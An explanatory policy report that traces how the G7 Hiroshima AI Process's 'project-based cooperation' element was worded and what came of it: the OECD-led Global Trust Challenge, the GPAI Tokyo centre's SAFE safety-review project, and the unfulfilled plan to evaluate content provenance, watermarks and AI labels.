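# Project-based cooperation under the G7 Hiroshima AI Process

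## What the G7 text promised

The G7 began the Hiroshima AI Process, its work on advanced AI, in May 2023 under Japan's presidency. In December 2023 the G7's digital ministers endorsed the main product of this work, the Hiroshima AI Process Comprehensive Policy Framework. The framework has four parts: an OECD report, a set of guiding principles, a code of conduct for AI developers, and "project-based cooperation". In the last part, which contains no rules, the ministers welcomed or listed joint projects, including a worldwide competition on trust, work at a planned centre in Tokyo, and two partnerships that some G7 governments already had.

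The G7 members are Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the European Union also takes part. The presidency rotates among the seven countries each year and the group has no permanent secretariat, so it relies on other organisations to do research and run projects. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly high-income countries, studies economic policy and adopted a widely used set of AI principles in 2019. UNESCO is the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, and its member states agreed a recommendation on the ethics of AI in 2021. The Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) is a smaller body that governments launched in June 2020 with the G7's support. Its experts come from universities, companies, labour unions, civil society and international organisations, according to MIC's *Establishment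 of the GPAI Tokyo Expert Support Center* (2024), a newsletter article from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. GPAI and the OECD's AI work combined in 2024 in what the OECD (2025) calls an integrated partnership.

### The four elements

The first element is a background study, the OECD's *G7 Hiroshima Process on Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. It presents G7 members' answers to a questionnaire about generative AI (systems that produce text, images and other content), which reflect the situation in the first half of 2023. The second is a list of twelve guiding principles. Eleven of them first appeared in October 2023 and were for organisations that develop advanced AI. In December, the ministers extended these to everyone who builds, deploys or uses such systems, "when and as relevant and appropriate", and added a twelfth on trustworthy and responsible use.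 The third is a code of conduct, which turns the eleven principles into more detailed actions for developers.

All of this is voluntary. *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process* (Habuka and Socol de la Osa, 2025) classes such documents as "soft law", guidance that nobody can enforce. Its long analysis of the framework includes only one sentence on project-based cooperation, the fourth element. The Government of Japan's (2024) public article on the framework explains the principles and the code and mentions the plan for a Tokyo centre, but does not mention project-based cooperation.

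### How the wording on projects changed during 2023

The idea of projects slightly predates the Hiroshima AI Process. In the G7 ministerial declaration of 30 April 2023, the digital ministers proposed talks on generative AI that would draw on the OECD for analysis and on GPAI "to conduct relevant practical projects". The leaders repeated this almost word for word in their Hiroshima communiqué of 20 May. *Ｇ７広島サミット* (2023), the Cabinet Office of Japan's digest of the summit, reproduces the communiqué. At that point GPAI was expected to conduct the projects, but nobody had said what they should be about.

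The G7 ministers' statement of 7 September 2023 introduced a topic for project-based cooperation. The ministers now planned to promote "project-based activities" that they "could" undertake with the OECD, GPAI and UNESCO, such as research into technical means of identifying disinformation made with AI, including information manipulation by foreign states. MIC's *Results of the G7 Digital and Tech Ministers' Meeting* (2023), a press release of the following day, mentions only this example when it covers the item. In the next paragraph of their statement, the ministers also welcomed the development of the Global Challenge, the competition on trust, which they expected to start later that year. The G7 was therefore already naming a specific project three months before the framework was complete.

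The leaders added very little on 30 October. In the G7's *Joint Statement by Group of Seven (G–7) Nations Leaders* (2023), they instructed ministers to finish the framework, "which includes project based cooperation", by the end of the year and to draw up a work plan. They named GPAI and the OECD as partners, but not UNESCO, and mentioned no specific project. On the same day, the European Commission's *G7 Leaders' Statement on the Hiroshima AI Process* (2023) listed the four elements as "pillars" and said the fourth was for "the development of responsible AI tools and best practices", a phrase already used in September. The Japanese ministry's newsletter later put the leaders' request more strongly, as a call to "further advance project-based cooperation with the GPAI and other organizations", whereas the leaders had named GPAI and the OECD as partners in developing the framework as a whole.

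The ministers met by video link on 1 December. MIC's *Results of the G7 Digital Technology Ministers' Meeting* (2023) lists only the OECD and GPAI as invited organisations. The full text of the framework is attached to the G7 ministers' statement of 1 December 2023, and its section on projects has three paragraphs, numbered 6 to 8. September's one worked example was research on telling apart AI-enabled disinformation. The ministers replaced it, without explanation, with ways of marking content at its source and of telling users when AI has made it. The change matters for judging results because looking for signs of AI in an unmarked image is a different task from reading a mark that somebody put there.

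Five days later the leaders endorsed the framework and the work plan in the *Joint Statement—Group of Seven (G–7) Nations Leaders Statement* (2023). They praised the guiding principles and the code of conduct by name and called on AI actors to support both. They did not mention the projects separately, and endorsed them only as part of the package.

### Paragraphs 6 to 8

The PDF of the December statement is the better version for checking these paragraphs, because the University of Toronto's web copy of the G7 statement (2023) omits the lists under paragraphs 7 and 8 and restarts the numbering in every section.

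In paragraph 6, the ministers welcomed the "coordinated efforts" of the OECD, GPAI, UNESCO and other partners on the Global Challenge, which aimed to propose and test ideas for promoting trust and countering disinformation. They also welcomed projects on generative AI that would help carry out the results of the Hiroshima AI Process, "including the projects supported by forthcoming GPAI Tokyo Center", but did not identify any of them. The Tokyo centre was still only an intention in December 2023 and opened in July 2024.

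In paragraph 7, the ministers expected the cooperation to "contribute to promoting evaluation" of reliable authentication and provenance mechanisms, which let users identify who originated a piece of content, and of labels that help users understand that AI generated it. In the seventh guiding principle, the G7 asks organisations to develop and deploy such mechanisms "where technically feasible", and gives watermarking as an example.

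**Content provenance** is the history of where a piece of content came from and how it changed, while **content authentication** is the check that it really comes from its stated source. For example, when a photographer takes a news picture, the camera attaches a record of the time, place and device. It seals the record with a cryptographic signature, a code that no longer matches if anyone alters the picture or the record. If a newspaper editor crops the picture, the editing software adds the crop to the provenance record and signs again. The newspaper then adds its own signature to the published version, which a reader's app can check to confirm that the picture came from the newspaper.

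Now suppose someone asks an image generator for the same street with water up to the rooftops. The generator can hide a **watermark** in the image, a pattern in the pixels that people do not notice but the right software can find. A social network that finds the watermark can place an **AI label** under the image, a notice telling users that AI made it. The network could also rely on the person who uploaded the image to say whether AI made it, but then the label is reliable only if that person is honest.

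All of these tools can fail in ordinary use. A screenshot of the genuine photograph loses the signed record, so a picture without provenance may still be real. Some generators leave no watermark. An authentic photograph can carry a false caption, and a reader may scroll past a label or take it to mean that the picture is false. An evaluation could measure how often signatures survive being posted on a social network, or what readers believe after seeing a label. The ministers proposed no test of this kind and did not say who should carry one out. Nearly two years later, Reuters' *OECD report finds growing transparency efforts among leading AI developers* (2025) reported that the use of watermarks, cryptographic signatures and content credentials remained limited beyond some large firms.

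Paragraph 8 covers sharing the benefits of AI "for the common good worldwide" with partners outside the G7, while reducing its risks. The ministers planned to "promote and deepen collaboration" on their joint initiatives and listed two, the U.S.-EU Administrative Arrangement on AI and the U.S.-UK-Canada Donor Partnership on AI for Development. They called the list non-exhaustive and added "for now". Each entry links to an existing government announcement, so the G7 was taking in arrangements that some of its members had already made. Japan, which held the presidency and had pushed the process along, is not named in either title.

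Paragraphs 6 and 7 deal with disinformation and trust in content, while paragraph 8 is about research and development aid. Later summaries tend to omit paragraph 8. In their slides *Hiroshima AI Process and Reporting Framework*, Teramura and Iida (2025), two senior figures in Japan's AI diplomacy, describe the fourth element as a search for technological solutions to problems such as disinformation. They mention the Global Challenge and possible projects with support from the Tokyo centre, but not the two partnerships.

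### UNESCO and the two meanings of "global challenge"

The competition's name is easy to misread as meaning that UNESCO and the G7 agreed to run projects applying AI to global challenges such as climate change, health or education. Writing about the framework does sometimes use the phrase in that sense. For example, *Shaping Global AI Governance*, a version of Habuka and Socol de la Osa's analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, has an entry headed "AI for global challenges" in its summary of the code of conduct.

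The December text lists UNESCO as a partner in the Global Challenge competition and in the work plan item that continues it. The OECD's call for partners also lists UNESCO among the organisations helping to set up the competition, along with GPAI, the Inter-American Development Bank and the IEEE Standards Association, which writes technical standards. Two other passages in the framework deal with using AI for the world's large problems, and neither mentions UNESCO. Paragraph 8 refers to the common good, and in the ninth guiding principle the G7 asks organisations to give priority to AI systems that address "the world's greatest challenges", notably the climate crisis, global health and education.

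### The work plan, and what the verbs commit anyone to

In item iii of their work plan for 2024, when Italy would hold the presidency, the ministers planned to continue project-based cooperation with the OECD, GPAI and UNESCO "through the Global Challenge and other potential opportunities". They also planned to explore ways to counter disinformation, transparency problems and other difficulties with generative AI. The item does not name the Tokyo centre or the two partnerships, though "other potential opportunities" may cover them.

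The verbs are mild throughout. The governments "welcome" projects, which means they approve of work that others are doing. They "expect" that cooperation will "contribute to promoting" an evaluation, but this is a forecast and doesn't commit anyone to carrying one out. "We plan to promote and deepen" comes closest to a promise, because the governments themselves would have to act, but they gave no measure of deeper collaboration. G7 ministers do sometimes use firmer language. In September they wrote that they "commit to develop" the guiding principles and the code of conduct, but a few paragraphs later they wrote that they "plan to cooperate" on projects.

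The December statement sets no budget for the projects and no deadline beyond a general reference to work in 2024. It also names no lead body for them and requires no one to report back. Three organisations and unnamed "other partners" share the Global Challenge, with none of them in charge. The same work plan went further on the code of conduct. Under item ii, the ministers undertook to develop a proposal for monitoring tools that would help organisations "stay accountable". This commitment led to the Reporting Framework, the OECD-run questionnaire for AI companies that opened in February 2025. The planned website for the Hiroshima AI Process was to carry policy news and a list of organisations committed to the code, but the plan did not mention a place for the projects.

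This difference persisted in later G7 statements. In 2024, under Italy's presidency, G7 ministers pledged to advance the framework in line with the work plan, and singled out the principles and the code. The code was also voluntary, but someone was assigned to follow it up. In 2026, G7 ministers welcomed a revised Reporting Framework, according to Digital Watch's *G7 digital and technology ministers agree on priorities on AI*.

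### Three questions for each project

With wording this loose, a project can flourish without owing the G7 anything. It can also gain a good deal from a single friendly sentence, because officials can show that sentence to a finance ministry or a possible partner. Three questions help to tell these cases apart:

- Did the ministers name the project in the December 2023 text?
- Did it begin after that text?
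- Do its own documents credit the Hiroshima AI Process?

Being mentioned in the text proves only that the G7 knew of the project. The OECD (2023) was already describing the competition in a flyer of July 2023, before the ministers first welcomed it, so the G7 text cannot have started it. The text might still have brought in money or partners afterwards, which is the influence to look for when a project is older than the text.

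It is useful evidence when a project's own documents credit the Hiroshima AI Process, but the people who write them may have reasons to overstate its influence. For example, the Japanese ministry's newsletter quotes the G7 statements of October and December 2023 and says that "in light of this" Japan proposed the Tokyo centre to GPAI. But the G7 ministers were already calling the centre "forthcoming" on 1 December, so the plan must be older than the sentence said to have prompted it. The ministry was also not neutral, since its minister had chaired the talks on that text. Silence is stronger evidence. If the people running a project never mention the Hiroshima AI Process, even where a link to the G7 would reflect well on them, it probably made little difference to them.

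## The Global Challenge to build trust in the age of generative AI

The Global Challenge, now called the Global Trust Challenge, is a competition for policies and technologies that help people judge what to trust when generative AI can produce convincing fakes in bulk. The competition had received proposals by July 2026, but information about what happened to them is much harder to find.

### Origins outside the G7

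The OECD has given two accounts of where the idea came from. *Rebuilding digital trust in the age of AI*, an OECD article advertising a conference in November 2025, traces it to a session at the OECD's ministerial meeting of December 2022. The session dealt with the disruption that fake content and fake online people cause when AI can produce them on a large scale. According to the article, it led the OECD and its partners to build a coalition for the competition. However, OECD (2024), a submission to a United Nations advisory body, states that the initiative "originated with globalpolicy.AI", a platform where eight international bodies, including the OECD, UNESCO, the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank, coordinate their work on AI.

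The two accounts are compatible if the topic came from the session and some of the partners came through the platform, though the OECD does not explain this in either text. In both accounts, the Global Challenge originated outside the G7, and the ministerial session took place five months before the Hiroshima AI Process began.

The OECD announced the competition on 19 July 2023, according to *Global Challenge To Build Trust In The Age Of Generative AI*, a press report by The Innovator. The OECD's *Call for Partners* named two "initial design partners", AI Commons and VDE. AI Commons is a group co-founded by Amir Banifatemi, who also founded the AI for Good Global Summit. VDE, a German association for electrical engineering and information technology, had 36,000 members according to The Innovator. Its head of AI, Sebastian Hallensleben, also co-chaired an OECD expert group on AI risk, which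 may explain VDE's role in designing the competition. GPAI, UNESCO, the Inter-American Development Bank and the IEEE Standards Association were working with the OECD and its two design partners to set it up.

In the call for partners, the OECD wrote that the G7 had encouraged it and GPAI to explore practical projects, including on disinformation, and that the partners were joining forces "in this context". The G7's general requests of April and May 2023 may therefore have helped the OECD justify or speed up a project it already had in mind.

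UNESCO's influence is clearest in how the call describes the problem. The OECD presented generative AI as a threat to "information as a public good", an idea it took from the Windhoek+30 Declaration, whose principles UNESCO's member states adopted in 2021. On this view, everyone depends on reliable information and governments should protect it, so disinformation also harms people it does not deceive. The call gives UNESCO no separate task, such as choosing the jury or running the pilots.

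### How the competition was meant to work

The plan is set out in a two-page flyer, the OECD's *Global Challenge to Build Trust in the Age of Generative AI*. It has three cycles spread over 24 months:

1. In the first cycle, anyone could answer an open call for policy and technology ideas. A jury of AI experts from around the world would choose which participants continued.
2. In the second, the remaining participants would receive resources to build working prototypes, and the jury would choose again.
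3. In the third, participants would receive more resources to pilot their prototypes with governments or other organisations and to show that they could work on a larger scale. The jury would then select the winners.

The organisers wanted mixed teams, which might include designers, programmers, people who knew the setting where the tool would be used, and "bilinguals" who could explain technology to policymakers and policy to technologists.

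Suppose a team proposed a tool that lets voters check whether a message about their polling place comes from the election office. In the first cycle, the team would describe the tool and say who should run it. In the second, it would build a version that works on an ordinary phone. In the third, it would try the tool with a real election office and show that a second country with different election rules could use it. Programmers could build the tool, but they would need an election official to tell them which messages voters actually receive and who has authority to sign them.

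The OECD promised that the competition would provide "tangible evidence about what works and what doesn't". The competition's design is better suited to finding promising ideas than to producing this evidence. Only teams that passed two rounds of judging would reach a pilot, so most ideas would drop out before anyone had tried them on real users. The OECD said the jury's task was to identify ideas that were feasible, innovative and likely to have an impact, so the jury would be predicting impact rather than measuring it. To learn whether the polling-place tool works, someone would have to compare how often voters believe false messages with and without it. The OECD did not ask for such a comparison in the flyer or the call, although the organisers could have added it later.

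In July 2023 the organisers had a design and a list of well-known partners, but still needed funds and some of the staff. The OECD invited sponsors to provide the operating budget, the prize money and contributions in kind, such as computing power, software, mentors and staff time, but gave no amounts. It also sought "implementers" to build parts of the competition and help run it day to day. The G7's welcome could have helped to attract this support, but the organisers do not name a sponsor on their pages or credit the G7 with finding one.

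### The timetable

In September 2023 the G7 ministers expected the competition to start by the end of that year, so its 24 months would have ended by December 2025. AI Commons' *Trust in the age of Generative AI*, an undated page that adds the World Bank to the partners, moved the announcement to 2024. A full competition would then have ended in 2026. The OECD's submission to the UN in March 2024 linked to a separate website for the competition but did not mention an opening date or any entries.

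On 15 November 2024, the OECD, VDE and six other organisations held the first Digital Trust Convention in Paris, a one-day conference on keeping public debate and markets trustworthy when bots and fakes are cheap to produce. The agenda in the OECD's *The Digital Trust Convention* includes a 20-minute session on the competition near the end of the day. The listed speakers were Banifatemi, Karine Perset, who led the OECD's work on AI, and Arnaud David, a public policy director at Amazon Web Services. The OECD does not describe Amazon as a sponsor, though the company's presence may suggest it was interested in becoming one.

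The session's title, "Exploring the full technology & policy solution space", suggests the Challenge was at an early stage. But if the three cycles were equally long, a competition that opened in December 2023 would have been in its prototype cycle by the time of the session. The agenda lists no competing teams or demonstrations.

Three months later the competition was on the programme of another Paris event, at the École normale supérieure (ENS). ENS's *Trust in the age of generative AI* (2025), the notice for a one-hour session on 11 February, calls it a "Global Challenge on Trustworthy AI" and describes it as already organised. The panellists were to discuss how to move it forward and involve everyone concerned. The organisers were apparently still working out how to get the competition going 19 months after the call for partners.

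The second Digital Trust Convention took place at Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal, on 6 and 7 November 2025. In an article published beforehand, the OECD said the convention would end with a discussion of a "Montreal Manifesto" and "the next phase of the Digital Trust Challenge". The Digital Trust Challenge is probably the Global Challenge under another name, since the OECD traced its work on digital trust back to the Global Challenge in the same article. It did not explain whether the "next phase" meant the prototype cycle or a restart of the competition. In its later summary of the convention, the OECD mentioned a "Montreal Memorandum" that set out a shared direction, but it did not mention the competition.

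The competition is also missing from the announcement of the third convention, scheduled for 4 December 2026 at the OECD in Paris. The organisers wanted this edition to launch "concrete initiatives, coalitions and instruments", with special attention to digital identities that protect privacy and to credentials for AI agents. Prototypes from the competition would have suited this programme. But the announcement was preliminary, and the hosts had changed. The OECD page lists neither VDE nor the OECD among the co-hosts for 2026, and it describes Hallensleben, still the programme chair, as co-founder of a different organisation, the Centre for a Positive Digital Future. The competition may have lost its place at the convention because of this change.

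The OECD's advice to the UN changed in a similar way. In March 2024 the OECD mentioned the competition as an example of international coordination. OECD (2026), its submission to the UN's new Global Dialogue on AI Governance, dated 30 April 2026, does not. Asked which existing initiatives the dialogue should build on, the OECD chose GPAI and the Reporting Framework for the Hiroshima code of conduct. The omission suggests that the OECD did not consider the competition one of its two best examples, even for an audience interested in international cooperation. Answers were limited to 300 words, so the omission does not mean that the competition had ended.

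### What is known about the entries

*The First UN Global AI Dialogue Day 2, Part 1* (Richardson, 2026), an attendee's account of a UN event, gives the clearest sign that people had entered the competition. It reports that 30% of the proposals came from the Global South, a loose term for the lower-income countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Marianna Richardson, who handles communications for the G20 Interfaith Forum and leads its AI working group, describes a side event on information integrity in Geneva on 7 July 2026. Speakers there presented the Global Trust Challenge as an effort involving the IEEE, UNESCO and what is evidently the OECD (the text has "ECD"). The challenge was meant to strengthen information integrity and "develop prototypes for safer AI systems".

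If this account is right, the first cycle's call for ideas had opened by July 2026 and people had responded. The account mentions prototypes only as a goal, so it does not show that any team had reached the second cycle. Richardson also credits "European broadcasters and G7 partners" with launching the competition, but the OECD's 2023 documents name no broadcaster among the founders. Broadcasters may have joined before the launch, or the summary may have merged several of the speakers' remarks.

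The 30% figure is difficult to interpret because Richardson does not give a total or explain how the organisers assigned a country to an international team. Richardson takes the figure as a sign of a shift away from approaches dominated by the big providers of AI infrastructure. It does show that the call reached people outside the richest countries. But the balance of power in a competition depends more on who sits on the jury, who funds it and which teams advance, and the account covers none of these.

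Twelve web searches and one news search turned up no launch date, total number of entries, selected teams, funding or results. The competition's website, the most likely place for these details, did not open. The searches did not cover the Mila and Inter-American Development Bank websites or the G7's 2024 documents, so some of the missing information may be public. For now there is no selected project to examine and no way to tell whether the jury has met.

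The date of the name change is uncertain for the same reason. The organisers and their hosts used at least three names between 2023 and 2025, and the earliest dated source for "Global Trust Challenge" is Richardson's account of July 2026. No announcement connects the new name with the old one. The evidence for a connection is that AI Commons, the OECD, UNESCO and the IEEE are linked to both, and that both concern disinformation.

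### From fake content to trustworthy AI systems

AI Commons now describes the competition quite differently. Its undated page *What would an AI system have to demonstrate to be trusted?* begins with the complaint that companies say their AI systems deserve trust but do not demonstrate it. The table compares this page with the OECD's 2023 plan.

| | OECD's flyer and call, 2023 | AI Commons' later page |
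|---|---|---|
| Problem | Disinformation, deepfakes and other manipulated content | AI systems that institutions are asked to trust without evidence |
| Field | Any policy or technology that builds trust and counters disinformation | Healthcare, education, public administration, journalism, financial services and research |
| Method | Open competition with a jury and three cycles | Work with partner institutions |
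| Planned results | Solutions that have passed a pilot and that others can adapt | Criteria for trust, standards of evidence, model contract terms, pilots and annual public reports |

The two aims call for different evidence. Under AI Commons' approach, for example, a hospital considering an AI system to read X-rays would ask the supplier for documents and audit records showing how the system performs, and for a way to challenge and correct its mistakes. It could write these demands into the contract. A patient who receives a fake video of one of the hospital's doctors recommending a useless drug needs to know whether the video is genuine. The supplier's records would not show this, and the person who made the video has no contract with the hospital.

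The aims of information integrity and safer AI systems overlap somewhat. A newsroom buying an AI writing tool would want evidence that the tool does not invent facts, which would also protect its readers from false reports. Richardson's account includes both aims, so the original plan may have broadened, or AI Commons may be describing its own part of a larger project. The ENS notice of February 2025 already had "trustworthy AI" in the competition's name, although its text was entirely about false and misleading information.

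AI Commons' page also leaves out most of what made the project a competition, including the open call, the jury and the prizes. AI Commons instead invites hospitals, universities, government agencies and newsrooms to become partners, with a preference for institutions outside the United States and the European Union. It plans to use its own "infrastructure stack" as the basis for each sector's criteria and to test that infrastructure through the Challenge. This could be efficient, since the partners would not have to start from nothing. But it also gives AI Commons an interest in criteria that suit its own tools, which is a good reason for someone else to check the results.

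The new focus makes the competition less likely to produce the evaluation of content provenance and AI labels that the G7 ministers hoped for. Even the original plan did not require one. The OECD mentioned neither provenance nor labels in the flyer or the call, so a team could have entered a watermarking tool, but nobody had to compare existing tools. AI Commons does list "provenance records" among the evidence that an institution might ask for. In the hospital's case, these could show where the X-rays used to train the system came from. A newsroom could come closer to what the ministers had in mind by requiring the supplier of an image generator to attach a signed record to every picture, though this requirement alone would not test how well the records work.

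## The GPAI Tokyo centre and the evaluation of provenance and labels

The GPAI centre in Tokyo opened on 1 July 2024, and by September 2025 its first project had led to two public reports and a database. The people who ran the project credit the Hiroshima AI Process for it. They set out to review existing work on AI safety and did not plan any tests of watermarks, signed records or AI labels.

### The centre and its budget

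The centre is part of the National Institute of Information and Communications Technology (NICT), a Japanese public research institute. NICT's *Establishment of GPAI Tokyo Expert Support Center* (2024), the announcement from opening day, describes it as the third such centre, after those in Paris and Montreal. Japan proposed it in December 2023, at the end of its year as GPAI's chair, and GPAI's ministerial council approved it that month. Its head is Yuko Harayama, an emeritus professor at Tohoku University who became a deputy director at the OECD in 2010, according to the GPAI Tokyo Centre's *Overview of GPAI Tokyo Expert Support Center*.

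The centre mostly supports other people's research. MIC describes its job as "operational and administrative assistance" for studies and projects by GPAI's experts, including projects on generative AI that promote the Hiroshima AI Process. For its first project, for example, the centre put out the call for participants. It also hoped to contribute technical knowledge. It argued in a set of slides on its activities, *GPAI東京専門家支援センターの活動について* (2024), that NICT does its own AI research and could therefore offer expertise that the two older centres lacked.

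The Japanese government pays for the centre, but MIC gives no separate figure for it. MIC's budget plan for the 2025 financial year lists the centre alongside a budget line for international cooperation on data flows and related matters. This line rose from 140 million yen in 2024 to 300 million yen (about 2 million US dollars) in 2025, the centre's first full year, and stayed at 300 million in the plan for 2026. The centre may explain part of the increase, but the same pages also cover internet governance, cross-border data and promotion of the Hiroshima code of conduct.

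In both years MIC put the centre under the heading of spreading the results of the Hiroshima AI Process. In the 2025 plan it added that the centre's projects would let Japan help shape international rules on generative AI and would benefit Japanese industry. The G7 link therefore helped the ministry explain its spending, though Japan might have wanted such a centre anyway.

### What the merger with the OECD changed

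Two days after the centre opened, GPAI's members met in New Delhi for a special summit that followed an agreement to combine GPAI with the OECD's work on AI. The merger increased the number of participating countries and regions from 29 to 45, according to the centre's slides. The merger also joined the two secretariats and combined GPAI's working groups and the OECD's network of AI experts into one expert community. The centre later renamed itself the Tokyo Centre of the GPAI Expert Community.

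The merger also created two kinds of project. *The Network of Centres of the GPAI Expert Community's Innovation Workshop*, an undated article on the OECD's AI website, describes "GPAI projects" as policy work that depends on consensus, and "GPAI-associated projects" as experimental or applied work that the three centres develop with scientific advisers. A study of how governments should regulate AI agents would suit a GPAI project, while a trial of a translation tool in several countries would suit a GPAI-associated project.

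The merger gave the OECD more influence over what the centre works on. GPAI already had an annual work plan, but member countries now approve it through the OECD. The GPAI Tokyo Centre's *Report on Participation in the 2025 Autumn GPAI Plenary Meeting* (2025) records that the OECD's secretariat presented the proposals for 2026 in November 2025. Those proposals covered the centres' associated projects as well as the joint ones.

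The merger seems to have had less effect on funding. The article on the workshop, published after the merger, still describes the three centres as "nationally funded hubs". A project in Tokyo therefore depends mainly on what Japan or an outside donor will fund.

A test of provenance tools would probably fit better among the associated projects, because it would be practical work and might show that a particular company's watermark fails, a result that 45 governments could find hard to endorse together. GPAI members can submit ideas for associated projects and try out the resulting tools, so any G7 government that wanted the evaluation in paragraph 7 could have proposed it.

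### The SAFE project

The centre's main project on generative AI was Safety and Assurance of Generative AI, or SAFE. Its question was how to assure the safety of generative AI as companies bring it to market, using practical methods that do not depend on regulation. The GPAI Tokyo Centre's *SAFE Project*, an undated page on its website, sets out three steps:

1. **Identify** the companies and initiatives working on AI safety.
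2. **Assess** how effective and feasible their solutions are, and coordinate between them.
3. **Deploy** the solutions by presenting them to GPAI's members and other partners.

GPAI approved SAFE and the centre together in December 2023, and its 2024 work plan described SAFE as a new project based on the Hiroshima AI Process. The final reports also credit the G7, quoting its request that GPAI "conduct practical projects" on generative AI, which G7 ministers first made in April 2023. The G7 therefore influenced SAFE, at least partly through this early request rather than the December framework. Two GPAI experts, Inma Martinez and Cyrus Hodes, also influenced the choice of topic. They had argued for such a project since late 2023 and became its leaders.

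The centre invited about 400 GPAI and OECD experts to apply and selected 18 for the project. They first met on 10 October 2024 and divided into three tracks: the technical safety of large language models (systems trained on huge amounts of text, such as those behind chatbots), the data these models use, and artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that can match people across a wide range of intellectual tasks. The project finished at the end of 2024, after seven working group meetings. The experts presented their results in Paris in February 2025, during a summit on AI, and the OECD published the reports that September.

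#### The report on language models

The first two tracks produced a joint report, *Technical Trustworthiness and Data Governance Assurance of Models* (Cortés, Yoshinaga and colleagues, 2025). It reviews how developers and AI safety institutes, which are mostly government bodies that test advanced models, check whether a model is reliable. The approaches include studying a model's internal workings, examining its training data, looking for patterns in its errors and deliberately attacking it to find weaknesses.

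They found no agreed standard. Developers choose their own checks, which nobody certifies. Some institutes keep the details of their tests secret so that developers cannot prepare a model to pass them. This is a sensible precaution, but it makes the tests hard for anyone else to judge. Engineers, regulators and policymakers also use words such as "safety" and "explainability" in different senses.

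The report ends with eight recommendations, which draw on feedback from experts in research, policy and industry. One is that AI safety institutes should cooperate closely enough to withstand political changes in any one country. Another is that AI incident reports should use measures from engineering, such as the average time between failures. The recommendations are informed opinion, and the project did not test them.

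#### The map of risks and solutions

The AGI track produced a database. *Mapping the Global AI Safety Risks and Solutions Landscape* (Hodes and Corruble, 2025) explains how the team built it. Researchers reviewed academic papers, company reports and existing databases, then sorted risks into broad categories such as misuse and loss of control. They used fixed templates to write about 80 short articles on risks and solutions, which experts then checked. Each article on a risk links to known ways of reducing it.

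An official worried about election deepfakes, for example, could start from the category of misuse, move to a narrower risk and follow the links to possible solutions. The article on each solution would explain how it works and its limits. If a risk had no linked solution, the official might decide to fund research on it. But Hodes and Corruble acknowledge that the map is not exhaustive, so a missing link might only mean that the team had not yet written the article.

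The project's supporters included organisations from outside the G7. The Mohammed Bin Rashid School of Government in Dubai led the work, and a French organisation, the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA, led the research. The Dubai school, the Tokyo centre and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced AI, contributed money. An AI safety institute in Beijing also took part.

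SAFE largely completed its first step, since the database and the reports bring together scattered information. It did much less of the second. Hodes and Corruble write that the database "primarily catalogs available solutions" and does not evaluate their effectiveness comprehensively. The database cites studies of effectiveness where they exist, but leaves readers to consult specialists before choosing a solution. SAFE also made only modest progress on the third step, since it presented results at summits, which is some way from putting a safety measure into use. The project had 18 experts and ended about three months after the first meeting, so it would have been surprising if it had achieved much more.

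The reports' official status is also weak. After the merger, SAFE became a project directly under the OECD, and the centre wrote in 2025 that the reports were going through approval at the OECD and GPAI. But both reports open with a notice that GPAI and OECD members did not approve them, because the experts had planned them before the merger, and that readers should not treat them as the members' position. Every G7 member belongs to GPAI, so none of the governments behind the Hiroshima AI Process has formally accepted SAFE's conclusions.

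### The centre's later projects

The centre said it would start a new initiative on generative AI in 2025. Only some of the projects it has reported on since then are specifically about generative AI.

| Project | Type | Progress by June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE | Directly under the OECD | Two reports and a database |
| Tokyo Innovation Workshop | GPAI-associated | Two-day meeting in May 2025 at which 12 groups designed possible projects |
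| Student Communities | GPAI-associated | Students investigate how society uses AI; they shared their progress online in January 2026 |
| Agentic AI | GPAI project with the OECD | Case studies based on interviews with companies and other organisations |
| Multilingual and Multicultural AI | GPAI-associated | Proposed for the 2026 work plan |

The workshop brought together more than 170 people. Its four themes were AI in lower-income countries, compatibility between different countries' AI rules, AI for many languages and cultures, and open-source AI. Provenance and labelling were not themes, though a group could have raised them under one of the four. The outcomes that the centre later reported included ideas for a consortium on multicultural AI and an initiative to strengthen AI industries and research in emerging countries.

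The agentic AI project is the closest thing to a sequel to SAFE. AI agents are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, and Cortés and colleagues had recommended that governments monitor them more closely. Merve Hickok, who co-wrote that report, then joined the new project. In November 2025 Hickok and Harayama presented a plan to collect examples of how organisations use agents, and other experts asked them to cover more countries and topics. They reported their findings at GPAI's next plenary in Paris, according to the GPAI Tokyo Centre's *Report on the Tokyo Centre's Participation in the GPAI Plenary Meeting* (2026). Neither the summary of that meeting nor the centre's account of the November plenary mentions the Hiroshima AI Process. By 2026 the centre's programme seems to have followed the joint GPAI and OECD plan more than the G7's 2023 text.

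### What happened to the evaluation in paragraph 7

None of the centre's projects had testing provenance tools or AI labels as its stated purpose. The closest is a short section on AI-generated content in the SAFE report by Cortés and colleagues. The section contains no test, but summarises earlier work by GPAI's group on social media governance, which asked how to build a reliable **detector**, a tool for determining whether AI made a piece of content. Elsewhere in the report, "provenance" refers to the history of the data used to train a model.

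The group argued that reliable detectors were realistic if companies had to design their generators to aid detection. It considered two methods. One is a watermark, which in text can be a slight preference for certain words that readers do not notice but software can measure. The other is a private log, in which the company keeps a copy of everything its generator produces and the detector searches these copies for a match. Cortés and colleagues trace this idea to a 2023 paper by Krishna and colleagues.

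Suppose a teacher suspects that a chatbot wrote a student's essay. A watermark detector would check whether the favoured words appear more often than expected by chance. With a log, the detector would search for a stored answer that closely resembles the essay. If the student had reworded every sentence, the watermark might be gone, but the search could still find the stored answer. However, logging requires the company to store what its users generate, and the company can only recognise the output of its own system. Cortés and colleagues expect a combination of the two methods to work better than either alone, but they give no detection or error rates to show how much better.

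The group's work did affect policy. Two of its authors, the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, gave evidence at a US Senate committee hearing that discussed its 2023 report. The group also talked to European lawmakers, and Cortés and colleagues credit these talks with additions to the EU's AI Act. Article 50 of the act requires providers of generative AI to mark their output in a form that machines can read and detect. This account comes from an interested party, since Alistair Knott co-wrote the SAFE report and also led several of the group's papers. Even so, it describes a clearer practical effect than SAFE had on the subject.

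The G7 deserves little credit for this. The social media group published its report in July 2023, before the ministers wrote paragraph 7. It worked on the tools for its own reasons and made a policy argument for them, and Cortés and colleagues do not connect its work to the Hiroshima AI Process. SAFE credits the process but did not test the tools.

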